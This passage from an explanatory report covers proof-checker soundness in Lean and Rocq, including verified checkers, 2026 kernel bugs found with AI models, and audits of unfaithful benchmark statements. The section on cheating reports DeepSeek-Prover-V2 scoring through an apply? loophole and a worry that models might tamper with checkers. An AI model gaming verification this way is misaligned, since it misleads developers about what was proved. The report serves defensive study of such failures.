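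After a few weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner concluded that it would never be fast enough, for two reasons. First, constructing and passing around the statements about sets took a lot of extra work. Second, the program had to check types before every step like computing `(fun x => x + 1) 3` to `3 + 1`. In type theory, a checker that knows the whole expression is well typed can usually conclude that 3 has the type the function expects. In set theory, it knows only that the value of the expression belongs to some set, and it can't infer anything about the parts from that, so Breitner's program had to work out their types and check that they fitted. He calls this extra work the "certification tax". He abandoned the program and published the code only for archival reasons.

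It left behind a useful tool for inductive types. Lean users define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its objects. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. The kernel generates the rules for induction and recursion from this list. This is complicated when a type refers to itself indirectly, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The official kernel replaces such a "nested" type with several types defined together, here trees and lists of trees, and then copies the results back. Some people worried that the theory behind this was flawed. Breitner thought mistakes were more likely in the code, because of its intricate bookkeeping.

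His verifying checker had to establish that the generated rules were true, so he had it prove them as ordinary Lean theorems. He then extended this part into a separate program, lean-inductive-models, which he announced on 17 August. It can construct every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic types: equality, quotients, a type with a single object, a type of pairs, and the natural numbers. Someone verifying a checker can then concentrate on those five.

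The verified checker that followed, con-leche, is written in Lean. De Moura credits both the program and its proof to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable and Claude Opus, under Breitner's heavy supervision. By November, Lean users were running con-leche on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

According to de Moura, con-leche's soundness theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is all the definitions, axioms and theorems a checker has accepted. The model follows Carneiro's translation of types into sets, which translates `False` to the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`. The theorem also limits which axioms con-leche can accept, because an environment with a contradictory axiom has no model.

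The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because Con-leche is meant to accept every kind of ordinary Lean proof, so a Lean proof of its soundness without one would come close to Lean's logic proving its own consistency.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which looks circular because bugs in that kernel prompted the project. An AI system wrote the proof, so the precautions for untrusted proofs also apply. However, the Arena's tests include a large export named con-leche, apparently the project, and Nanoda, lean4lean and most of the other complete checkers accept it. A bug that let through a faulty soundness proof would have to be present in all of them.

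A checker that rejected everything would also satisfy the soundness theorem, so only tests can show that con-leche is useful. In the Arena's late-November results, it gave no wrong verdict on the 247 tests that have a right answer, though it declined nine of them. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Breitner's first plan failed because it was too slow, but con-leche's soundness proof adds no run time because it covers every run in advance.

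### Con-ron

Con-leche's soundness proof covers its Lean source code. Lean's compiler turns that code into a program, which relies on Lean's runtime, including a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. A bug in the compiler or runtime could make the program accept something that the source code would reject. De Moura therefore writes that con-leche is "not bulletproof".

To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm. In essence, con-ron accepts a proof only if con-leche's algorithm would, so con-leche's soundness theorem carries over. The guarantee depends on con-leche's assumptions about set theory, on Aeneas representing the Rust code correctly in Lean, and on the Rust compiler working correctly.

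De Moura recommends running both checkers. A mistake in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to occur in Rust's as well, so a false proof is unlikely to pass both. This seems right for accidental errors, and the approach took far less work than verifying a compiler. But it only makes accepting a false proof improbable, whereas Candle's theorem covers the compiler. De Moura says that the Lean developers want to verify parts of their compiler.

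### What the proofs leave out

None of these theorems covers the physical computer. Candle's goes furthest, down to the machine code, but it assumes that the processor matches its formal description, and a faulty memory chip could still change a result. Repeating the check on a different machine is an easy way to guard against such errors.

The theorems also apply only to particular versions of particular programs. The Lean developers are simplifying the rules that kernels implement, and Breitner has to make the same changes in con-leche and repair its proof each time. Size is also a problem, since some Lean projects now exceed 50 million lines and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. According to de Moura, the current way of running external checkers does not scale that far, and his team is working on compact export formats and on ways to check a project piece by piece.

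A sound checker also helps only if someone runs the proof through it. As of Buzzard's November 2026 post on his Xena blog, nobody had systematically run the tests he recommends on the Lean code in OpenAI's October release.

Finally, soundness concerns the formal statement, not what people take it to mean. This applies even to con-leche's own soundness theorem, which someone has to read to confirm that it expresses soundness.

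## Attempts to break the checkers

Most users of Lean and Rocq rely on the systems' official kernels, which nobody has proved sound. The case for trusting these kernels rests largely on how hard people have tried to break them and how often they have succeeded. Breaking a kernel means making it accept a proof of `False`, from which any theorem follows.

### The record before 2026

Paulson counts about one soundness error a decade in Isabelle, in 2005, 2015 and 2025. Rocq's developers keep a longer record, a file of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0, and the copy shipped with Coq 8.20 is about 800 lines long. Bug counts are a poor way to compare systems, because a system with many users and a public list of its mistakes will have more known bugs than an equally flawed one that few people examine.

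Lean's founders wanted a simpler kernel partly because of periodic reports of problems in Rocq. For a while this seemed to work. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel in any release of Lean 3. Lean 4 kept the C++ kernel but extended it for speed, adding arithmetic on very large numbers, nested inductive types, and a built-in rule for extracting one component of a structure (a "projection"). These additions introduced some soundness bugs, one of which Carneiro found while verifying lean4lean. The old external checkers also stopped working with Lean 4, so the kernel lost these independent checks just as it became more complicated.

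Carneiro doubts that ordinary testing helps much in finding soundness bugs, because they are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. A patient, deliberate search for them is a better test, and since 2026 AI models have made such searches easy to run.

### Searches by AI models

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, search kernels for proofs of `False` for about 72 hours. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean, and none in Lean's official kernel.

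The model found seven soundness bugs in Rocq and none in Lean, but the comparison is uneven because experts gave it more precise hints about where to look in Rocq. The experiment shows that a model can find real soundness bugs in a mature kernel within days. It is much weaker evidence that Lean's kernel had none, and people using newer models found several there that summer.

More Rocq bugs became public in August. OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, lists three that allow a proof of `False`. Two are in the kernel's check that recursive functions always stop, which is needed because a function that never stops can be used to prove that a number equals its own successor. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) describes a gap in this check, introduced in Coq 8.20 and fixed in Rocq 9.2.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* describes another, for which the developers had proposed a fix but not merged it.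 The third bug, in OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, affects the ordering of universes and had no fix when the entry appeared. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records that Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed its own report of the bug with Rocq 9.3.0 in early October. OSV does not state whether any of the three were among Stérin's seven.

Two of these bugs don't show up in Rocq's list of the axioms a theorem uses (the equivalent of Lean's axiom list), because the fault is in the program that produces the list's contents.

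### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for nearly a century. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository that appeared to disprove it. He had produced it with AI assistance, it contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

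The proof was wrong. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the error to a bug in the kernel, reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix an hour later. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian's post on the discussion site Tildes, reproduces much of the developers' account.

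The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. When the kernel replaced a nested type with simpler types, it could drop some of the type's arguments before checking them. An ordinary Lean file could not trigger this, because Lean checks the same arguments earlier, when it reads the file. The attacker needed a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. The developers describe the fault as a coding mistake, and Lean's logic was sound on this point.

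nanoda did check those arguments. But it had an unrelated flaw, a missing check in its handling of projections, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which had been repaired about a week before the Lean bug came to light. The false proof put an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept in the place where the official kernel never looked. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner's guess is that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available, so several people found them at once.

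The Collatz case partly supports the advice to run several kernels, because the proof needed a bug in each of two programs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. But the advice is only reassuring if it is very hard to find a bug in each program and exploit both in one proof, and here somebody did so with the help of an AI model. lean4lean would not have caught the proof either, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's and had the same gap. With a slightly outdated nanoda, all three checkers could have accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture is false.

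An attacker must therefore find one more bug for each extra kernel, provided that the kernel is current and its author did not copy the official code. Comparator alone would not have helped. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the patched version, urge anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Frequent updates are also risky. A Hacker News commenter on the case worried that a model trying to get its proof accepted would tamper with the distribution of the checker, and expected such attempts to be much more common than soundness bugs.

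### Lean's other fixes that summer

Lean's release notes for July to September list soundness bugs in five versions, but some bugs appear more than once. The Lean Language Reference notes for version 4.33.0 repeat both July bugs, and Lean 4.34.0 (2026) highlighted three "soundness issues" on 14 September that Lean 4.33.1 (2026) had already fixed in August. The lists total thirteen, but there were eight different bugs, plus one that the developers call only a possible soundness issue. The table lists each bug under the release that first fixed it.

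| First fixed | Soundness bugs | Found by | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July (4.32.1) | One in the kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | None on comparator |
| 28 July (4.32.2) | One in the kernel (the Collatz case) | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Comparator vulnerable; current nanoda not |
| 10 August (4.33.0) | Three more | Not named | Comparator vulnerable to one |
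| 21 August (4.33.1) | Two in the kernel, one in the runtime | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | nanoda fooled by one |

The bugs differ a lot in severity. The one Hulin found matters little in practice. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could use it only from a program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

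Selsam's three reports are more troubling. In one, the kernel saved time by chaining together equalities it had already confirmed. Because its equality test is only approximate, the result of a test could then depend on which tests it had run before. An OpenAI agent used this to build two different false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. Another bug was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. When the test got stuck, the kernel carried on instead of rejecting the expression. Nanoda, which was written separately, also accepted the resulting false proof, apparently because it had the same weakness, whereas the Collatz proof had needed two unrelated mistakes. The Lean developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.

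The remaining bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for every Lean program, including the kernel. A counter could overflow and corrupt memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove `False`. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they do not cast doubt on proofs written in good faith. The developers still added several safeguards. The kernel now rechecks the induction and recursion rules it generates, and by default it rejects numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, its library for very large numbers, because older versions had bugs that could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. The portable Linux releases had been using one of the older versions.

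Carneiro had singled out nested types, projections and large numbers as additions to the Lean 4 kernel, and much of the summer's trouble came from them.

### More kernels or smaller ones

In a comment quoted by the security site Openwall (2026), de Moura wrote of the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening" and that AI models are very good at exploiting such bugs. He proposes having many independent kernels and testing them in the open, and the Lean FRO promised after the case to invest in both.

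Most of the testing happens in the Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner announced in January 2026. By late February it had five checkers: the official kernel, lean4lean, nanoda, a deliberately simple kernel by Breitner, and an unfinished one in Python. Breitner offered a drink at the next Lean event to anyone who could break his simple kernel, since every hole would reveal a missing test. Writing the tests had already uncovered problems in nanoda and lean4lean.

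The Lean Kernel Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. In late November it listed 36 checkers, including some written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. The official kernel gave no wrong verdict, while the bottom nine each accepted at least one invalid proof. A perfect score shows that a checker resists the tricks people have already thought of, but it is little evidence that the checker would resist a new one. The bugs found in the official kernel that summer were new to everybody.

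The number 36 also overstates how many independent checks a user can get. The official kernel appears twice, in its released and nightly versions, and several other entries are variants of one another. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation". Breitner noted in February that there was no clear specification of what a Lean checker should do beyond what the official kernel did. Even authors who start from scratch may therefore reproduce the kernel's mistakes if they match its behaviour closely.

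In his reply to the Collatz case, *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic, Paulson says he thinks the trouble starts with how much the kernel has to do. He concedes that for all he knows someone will find "a new and monstrous bug" in Isabelle tomorrow, but he objects that the systems that store proof terms, chiefly those based on dependent type theory such as Lean and Rocq, seem to need everything in the kernel. HOL Light's kernel can do almost no computation and has no built-in notion of a recursive function or a tree. Code outside the kernel builds these from simpler definitions and has to prove that they behave as expected. If that code has a bug, the construction fails, but no false theorem results. Lean's and Rocq's kernels have built-in rules for inductive types and evaluate recursive functions themselves, so a mistake in this part can make any statement provable, including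 false ones.

As one Hacker News commenter objected, every proof assistant has to do this work somewhere, whether or not people call that part the kernel. But only mistakes inside the kernel can produce false theorems. The bugs of 2026 fit Paulson's diagnosis. The Collatz bug was in the rules for nested types, and two of the three Rocq bugs that OSV lists were in the check on recursive functions. Isabelle and HOL Light handle both nested types and recursive functions outside the kernel.

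Isabelle's good record supports Paulson less than it seems to, because nearly all of it dates from before AI models could search for these bugs. Breitner mentions that the recent spike in bug discoveries also reached other proof assistants. But the Lean developers' own work lends Paulson's view some support. Breitner's lean-inductive-models, which proves the rules for inductive types as theorems, does much of what Paulson recommends, and it caught both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs that used the chaining bug.

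The two remedies can be combined. Users can already run several kernels, which would have stopped most of the attacks above. Shrinking the kernel would remove some sources of such bugs, but it can only happen gradually because Lean's users have millions of lines that depend on the present rules. A verified checker such as con-leche is a third option, since its proof of soundness covers the complicated parts too.

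### Flaws outside the kernel

Some attacks avoid the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a very short false proof that Lean accepted. The proof used native evaluation, so the kernel never checked the decisive step. Trail of Bits had found the underlying flaw with the help of GPT-5.6.

The attack can be detected from the axiom list, which includes the extra axiom for the compiled calculation. Comparator, with its usual settings, would reject the proof because of that axiom. So the result is a problem only for people who accept Lean proofs without checking the axioms, or who allow native evaluation in proofs from strangers.

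In *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me), Gopinathan, who had traced the Collatz bug, also tested lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean with a proof that decompressing a file always recovers the original. He stripped out the theorems and documentation and set a Claude agent to attack the program over a weekend. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime that was present in every version of Lean up to then. It also found a way to make lean-zip's unverified archive parser fail.

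This result is encouraging for verification but less so for the software underneath. A memory error in the runtime can affect proof checking. Selsam's overflowing counter was also in the runtime, and it led to a proof of `False`. A second checker that does not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, guards against errors of this type.

### Cheating without being asked

In most cases so far, someone set out to find a bug and used an AI model to do it. Breitner has not seen a model attack a checker on its own initiative when asked only for a proof. He mentions only what he calls "publicity stunts", in which someone made an agent look sneaky. He works on the checkers and follows reports of bugs in them, so he is well placed to notice such an attack, but a successful one would be hard to see.

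In one clear case, a model benefited from a flaw outside the kernel. At least three solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were counted as correct although they proved nothing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces them to `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the tactic could report success when no theorem had passed the kernel's check, and the usual `sorry` warning did not appear. One solution was to a problem in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and two were to problems in PutnamBench, which draws on an American university competition. The Lean developers have fixed the bug.

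Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are too few to support such a broad claim. A model would try the `apply?` tactic anyway, and the three cases can be explained without the model having any notion of cheating, since the tactic sometimes seemed to work and the program judging the answers accepted the result. Still, this is close to what Rute had feared, a model that benefits from a gap between what Lean reports and what the kernel has checked.

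Breitner's observation and the DeepSeek case are compatible, because a model can use a hole in Lean without looking for one. A developer who trusts the score will not find out. Protecting against this is much simpler than protecting against a deliberate attack on the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using patched versions of Lean, checking the axiom list, and applying the strictest available verification during training as well as in the final test.

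They also list the `apply?` bug among the problems that comparator does not solve. This seems mistaken, at least for the case they describe, because comparator runs the proof through the kernel itself.

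## Audits of formal statements

A formal statement can claim more or less than intended. One that claims more is usually false and so can't be proved, while one that claims less is easier to prove than the original.

### A false Fermat and an easy Goldbach

Kevin Buzzard's post on Xena gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is too strong because it allows a, b and c all to be 0. Fermat meant positive whole numbers, so adding the conditions 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c repairs the statement. The false version would do more damage as an assumption than as a goal, because a theorem that began "if Fermat's Last Theorem holds" would assume something false, and anything follows from a false assumption.

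*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) contains a deliberately weakened version of the Goldbach conjecture, the conjecture that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. The version keeps the ordinary definition of a prime and adds no axioms, but in effect it replaces the condition p + q = n with p + q − n = 0. The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 5 − 7 = 0. The new condition therefore means only that p + q is at most n.

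For n = 20, the correct answers are 3 and 17, or 7 and 13, but the proof uses 3 and 3. Their sum is 6, and Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0 for natural numbers, so the condition holds. The same pair works for every even number from 6 up, so the proof needs no number theory.

All six kernel checks in Comparator Live, a version of comparator, correctly accepted the proof. The theorem is true, but it isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis then tested the pair with exact arithmetic on 999,998 even numbers, and it had the right sum for only one of them, which must be 6.

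Karazoupis planted this flaw deliberately, and in a short statement, so his experiment does not indicate how often such flaws occur by accident. Estimating that frequency requires examining statements that people and AI systems tried to write correctly.

### How statements go wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited benchmarks, the problem collections that developers use to test AI provers, and sorted the faults they found.

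**Missing hypotheses.** A 1991 competition problem is to prove that the segments joining every two of 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement was false.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omitting a condition typically makes a problem easier. That is true when the condition belongs to the conclusion. One exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p that divides 312) for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version left out the condition on p, so a prover could choose p = 1 and offer the one-element subgroup, which is always normal. But a theorem with a missing hypothesis covers more cases, so it is harder to prove, or false.

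A theorem sometimes remains true when its formal version omits a condition. The paper's leading example is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that the vector space is finite-dimensional. The paper calls this condition essential. However, the result holds in every vector space given the axiom of choice, which ordinary Lean mathematics includes, so the omission only makes the exercise more general.

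**Wrong domain.** Another problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. N has all of these and also 1, so M is strictly contained in N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so subtraction can't go below 0. The formula for N then gives 5 when b is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and N becomes 5, 10, 17 and so on. This N lacks 2, so it is strictly contained in M, and the formal statement is false.

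Some formal statements omit part of the original problem. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires proving an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determining when equality holds. Several versions of the miniF2F benchmark keep only the inequality, while a later version restores the condition for equality, which is that the triangle must be equilateral. A 1981 olympiad problem requires the value of f(4, 1981) for an extremely fast-growing function f, but its Lean version requires only a rule that would help compute it. The Lean code for the roughly 38 OpenAI papers omits the main result entirely.

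**Contradictory assumptions.** A theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other is vacuously true and applies to nothing. One olympiad problem concerns an infinite periodic word in the letters a and b whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so Lean counts 0 as a period of every word. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, and a short proof can derive any conclusion from them without using any facts about words. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

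Zero causes the same trouble in a problem about a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, …. The hypothesis is that for every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version also includes the case n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence satisfies the hypothesis, so the theorem is vacuously true.

### Division by zero

A function in Lean must have a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib assigns values where mathematicians would leave an expression undefined. Dividing by 0 gives 0, for example, and so does taking the real square root of a negative number. These conventions alarm many people at first.

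Paulson replies that the conventions rarely matter and that a wrong definition cannot make the system inconsistent. A definition only names something one could write out in full, so it does not let the system prove anything new. Theorems that use a wrong definition are still true, but they are about something other than what the reader expects.

One alternative is a logic with a third truth value for undefined statements. In *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, Paulson (2021) objects that this would force mathematicians to give up classical logic for very little in return.

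His claim that the conventions rarely matter holds as long as nobody actually divides by zero. In most theorems the denominator cannot be zero, so the value at zero never comes up. But sometimes it does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a textbook inequality about two lists of numbers:

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² ≤ (1·a₁² + … + n·aₙ²) · (b₁²/1 + … + bₙ²/n)

The Lean version numbers the terms from 0 to n − 1 instead of 1 to n. Let n = 1 and let both numbers be 1. The left side is 1. On the right, the only term of the first sum is 0·1² = 0, and the only term of the second is 1²/0, which Lean also evaluates to 0. The statement becomes 1 ≤ 0. The main mistake is the numbering, but Lean's convention for division by zero turned an undefined expression into a false inequality that looks ordinary.

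Division of natural numbers causes another problem because it drops the remainder. In the natural numbers, 1/2 is 0, so 1/2 · 2 is 0, while in the rational numbers 1/2 · 2 is 1. A Lean statement that leaves the type open can therefore have two different correct answers.

### What the benchmark audit counted

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other groups had repaired and republished some of these, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 entries in total. It produced 4,833 findings.

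Most findings are warnings. When a checker meets a subtraction a − b in the natural numbers, for example, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is at most a. If it fails, it reports a possible problem. The main categories were:

| What the checkers flagged | Findings |
|---|---|
| Division, remainder or inverse that might involve zero | 1,518 |
| Natural-number subtraction that might stop at zero | 796 |
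| Functions such as the square root, possibly outside their usual domain | 540 |
| Whole-number division that might drop a remainder | 538 |
| Declared axioms | 199 |
| Statements with a counterexample | 79 |

The paper counts 398 findings as mechanically certified, meaning the audit has concrete evidence for each, such as specific numbers that refute the statement or a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other.

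Dividing either total by the number of entries would not give an error rate. The same problem appears in several variants and may be counted each time, and one statement can trigger several warnings. Many warnings are also harmless, because the hypotheses rule out the bad case in a way the checker failed to recognise. The team examined 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 13 were false alarms.

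Even the certified total is misleading, because 208 of the 398 defects come from ProverBench, which has only 325 problems. Nearly all of the 208 are facts that the files declare as axioms. A prover could cite the axiom instead of proving anything, which is a serious flaw in a benchmark, but it does not mean the statement is a bad translation. The other twelve variants have about 190 certified defects among almost 10,000 entries, many of them duplicates.

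The count also misses errors, because a checker that looks for suspicious arithmetic cannot detect when a Lean statement omits half of the written problem. The audit therefore also tested language models on 92 problems, most of which had errors that people had already reported or corrected. Each model checked every problem for six kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. The models did best on wrong definitions and missing conditions, and worst on statements that misrepresent the problem without an obvious omission. A model like this can narrow down what people need to read, but a person still has to check the statements it flags.

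### Scores that move both ways

Faulty statements can also lower AI provers' scores by making problems unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable, corrected the statements by hand, and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the faulty versions. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

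Repairs can also lower a score. In ProofNet#, a corrected edition of ProofNet, people repaired statements that had been easier than the original exercises, and the provers in the audit solved a smaller share of the corrected edition. A single benchmark can contain both faults that raise its score and faults that lower it. These can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound. Twenty problems and two small provers are too few to estimate the size of either effect, but they show that a score can be wrong in either direction.

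When a benchmark problem has a known solution, someone can eventually use it to notice that the Lean version doesn't match the problem, but an open problem has no known solution to compare.

### Open problems with the wrong statement

Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a public collection of problems in Lean. The paper about it, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), counts 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Others are solved problems or small tests of whether the definitions behave as they should. Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements so far. The paper attributes about 87% of these to the translation into Lean and the rest to omissions or errors in the written source.

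Some of the translation errors are tiny. One contributor put a bracket in the wrong place, so Lean took the limit of the claim "f(n)/n is infinite" instead of the limit of f(n)/n. Another defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. Lean counts the coefficients beyond the highest power as 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.

Other errors come from a library term with an unexpected meaning. One problem asks whether a group can be split into cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes. The contributor used Mathlib's general notion of a partition, which for subgroups only requires the pieces to generate the group together, a much weaker condition than covering it.

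An audit of 100 statements drawn at random from an early release found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four could not be proved, and three were weaker than the original. This audit gives a better estimate of the error rate than the 291 corrections, which include only the errors people have found.

The paper calls 14% a lower bound, and the true figure for research problems is probably higher. The sample left out open problems, and 43 of the 100 statements were tests or basic facts about definitions. Nearly all of those 43 already have a proof in the collection, which shows that they aren't false, though they can still be unfaithful. However, only three of the 100 statements were easier than they should have been, and those are the errors that produce undeserved successes.

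The risk of mistranslation also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests language models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which an AI system translated into Lean. It argues that the risk is relatively low for such conjectures because they avoid long chains of definitions. This seems right about definitions, but Buzzard's Fermat and Karazoupis's Goldbach are also about whole numbers, so short statements in elementary arithmetic still need careful checking.

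### Erdős problems and their loopholes

Many of the best-documented cases come from the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed during the twentieth century. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A Lean version of such a problem can match the written source exactly and still miss what Erdős wanted to know.

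Problem 728, for example, asked whether there are a, b and n such that a and b are larger than some fixed fraction of n, a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n. As written, this is trivial, because a = b = n works. Both products are then n!·n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than any constant times log n once n is large.

The repaired version adds an upper limit, so a + b can exceed n only by an amount comparable to log n. This rules out the trivial answer, since b = n is much too large. *Formal Conjectures* classifies this as a mathematical error in the source, the only one among its 291 corrections.

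The problem later received a real solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, produced a formal proof on 6 January 2026, building on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro. The paper describes #728 as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved on its own with no earlier solution in the literature.

Problem 918 comes from a question Erdős and András Hajnal asked about infinite graphs in which every subgraph of a certain infinite size needs at most countably many colours. A later source dropped "at most", a change of one symbol, and so required every such subgraph to need infinitely many colours. That is impossible, because such a subgraph can have no edges and so need only one colour. Users of Bloom's website found this loophole. DeepMind's AlphaProof, an AI prover, found a trivial solution for a stricter notion of subgraph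 in a draft of the Lean version.

Sources disagree about what was wrong with the Lean statement of Erdős problem 124. Aristotle proved that statement in November 2025, and some people called it the first open Erdős problem solved by an AI system. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a different fault, an extra hypothesis that the proof turned out not to need.

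Bloom gives the most detailed explanation in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Erdős and three co-authors asked a hard version of the question in a 1996 paper. In 1997 Erdős asked an easier version in two obscure collections of problems. Aristotle solved the easier version, and its proof does not appear to address the harder one. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have miswritten the problem in 1997.

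If Bloom is right, "loophole" is only partly fair, because the Lean statement matched something Erdős had published, and checking it against that source would have revealed no error. It took someone who knew the problem's history to see that the easy version was not the one that mattered. Within an hour of the first post, Buzzard had asked in the same thread for this kind of confirmation "before everyone goes crazy".

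Ambiguity also affects counts of solved problems. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind agent, resolved nine Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the nine statements belong to only seven problems, four of which the agent settled unambiguously. Of the other three, the agent settled two of three parts of one and only a variant of another.

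The answer to the remaining one, problem 741, depends on which of three reasonable meanings "density" has. The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share never settles on one value, so mathematicians use an upper density and a lower density. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open.

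Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 conjectures, and Bloom chose the statements. Where a problem had several possible meanings, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. An AI pipeline wrote 18 of the Lean statements, and he reviewed each of those against the original problem. This process is slow and depends on one expert's judgement, but it prevents disputes about what an AI system has solved.

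Kevin Barreto, who had announced the first proof of problem 728, wrote in Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that he had pushed for a project to translate AI solutions to Erdős problems into Lean instead of having people grade them. The others on the project turned this down because of the effort of verifying the formal statements.

### Catching errors before a proof depends on them

Trying to prove a formal statement is one of the best ways to test it. AlphaProof regularly attempts to prove and disprove statements in Formal Conjectures, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find that the statement was faulty. A surprisingly easy proof often means the statement was too weak, and a quick disproof often means a condition is missing. Contributors also write small tests for each new definition. For example, someone who defines density can test the definition by proving that the even numbers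 have density one half. These tests and other basic facts make up more than a third of the collection.

These tests, like a proof of the main theorem, can catch a definition that is plainly broken but are less likely to catch one that is slightly too generous. Buzzard describes a Lean proof, by the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Understanding the theorem's formal statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI system wrote, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

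The proof's success is good evidence that no definition accidentally left a group off the list of finite simple groups, because the theorem would then be false and the proof would have failed. But if a definition accidentally described an additional group, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true. Only a reader of the definitions, or a separate proof that every group on the list belongs there, would find that mistake.

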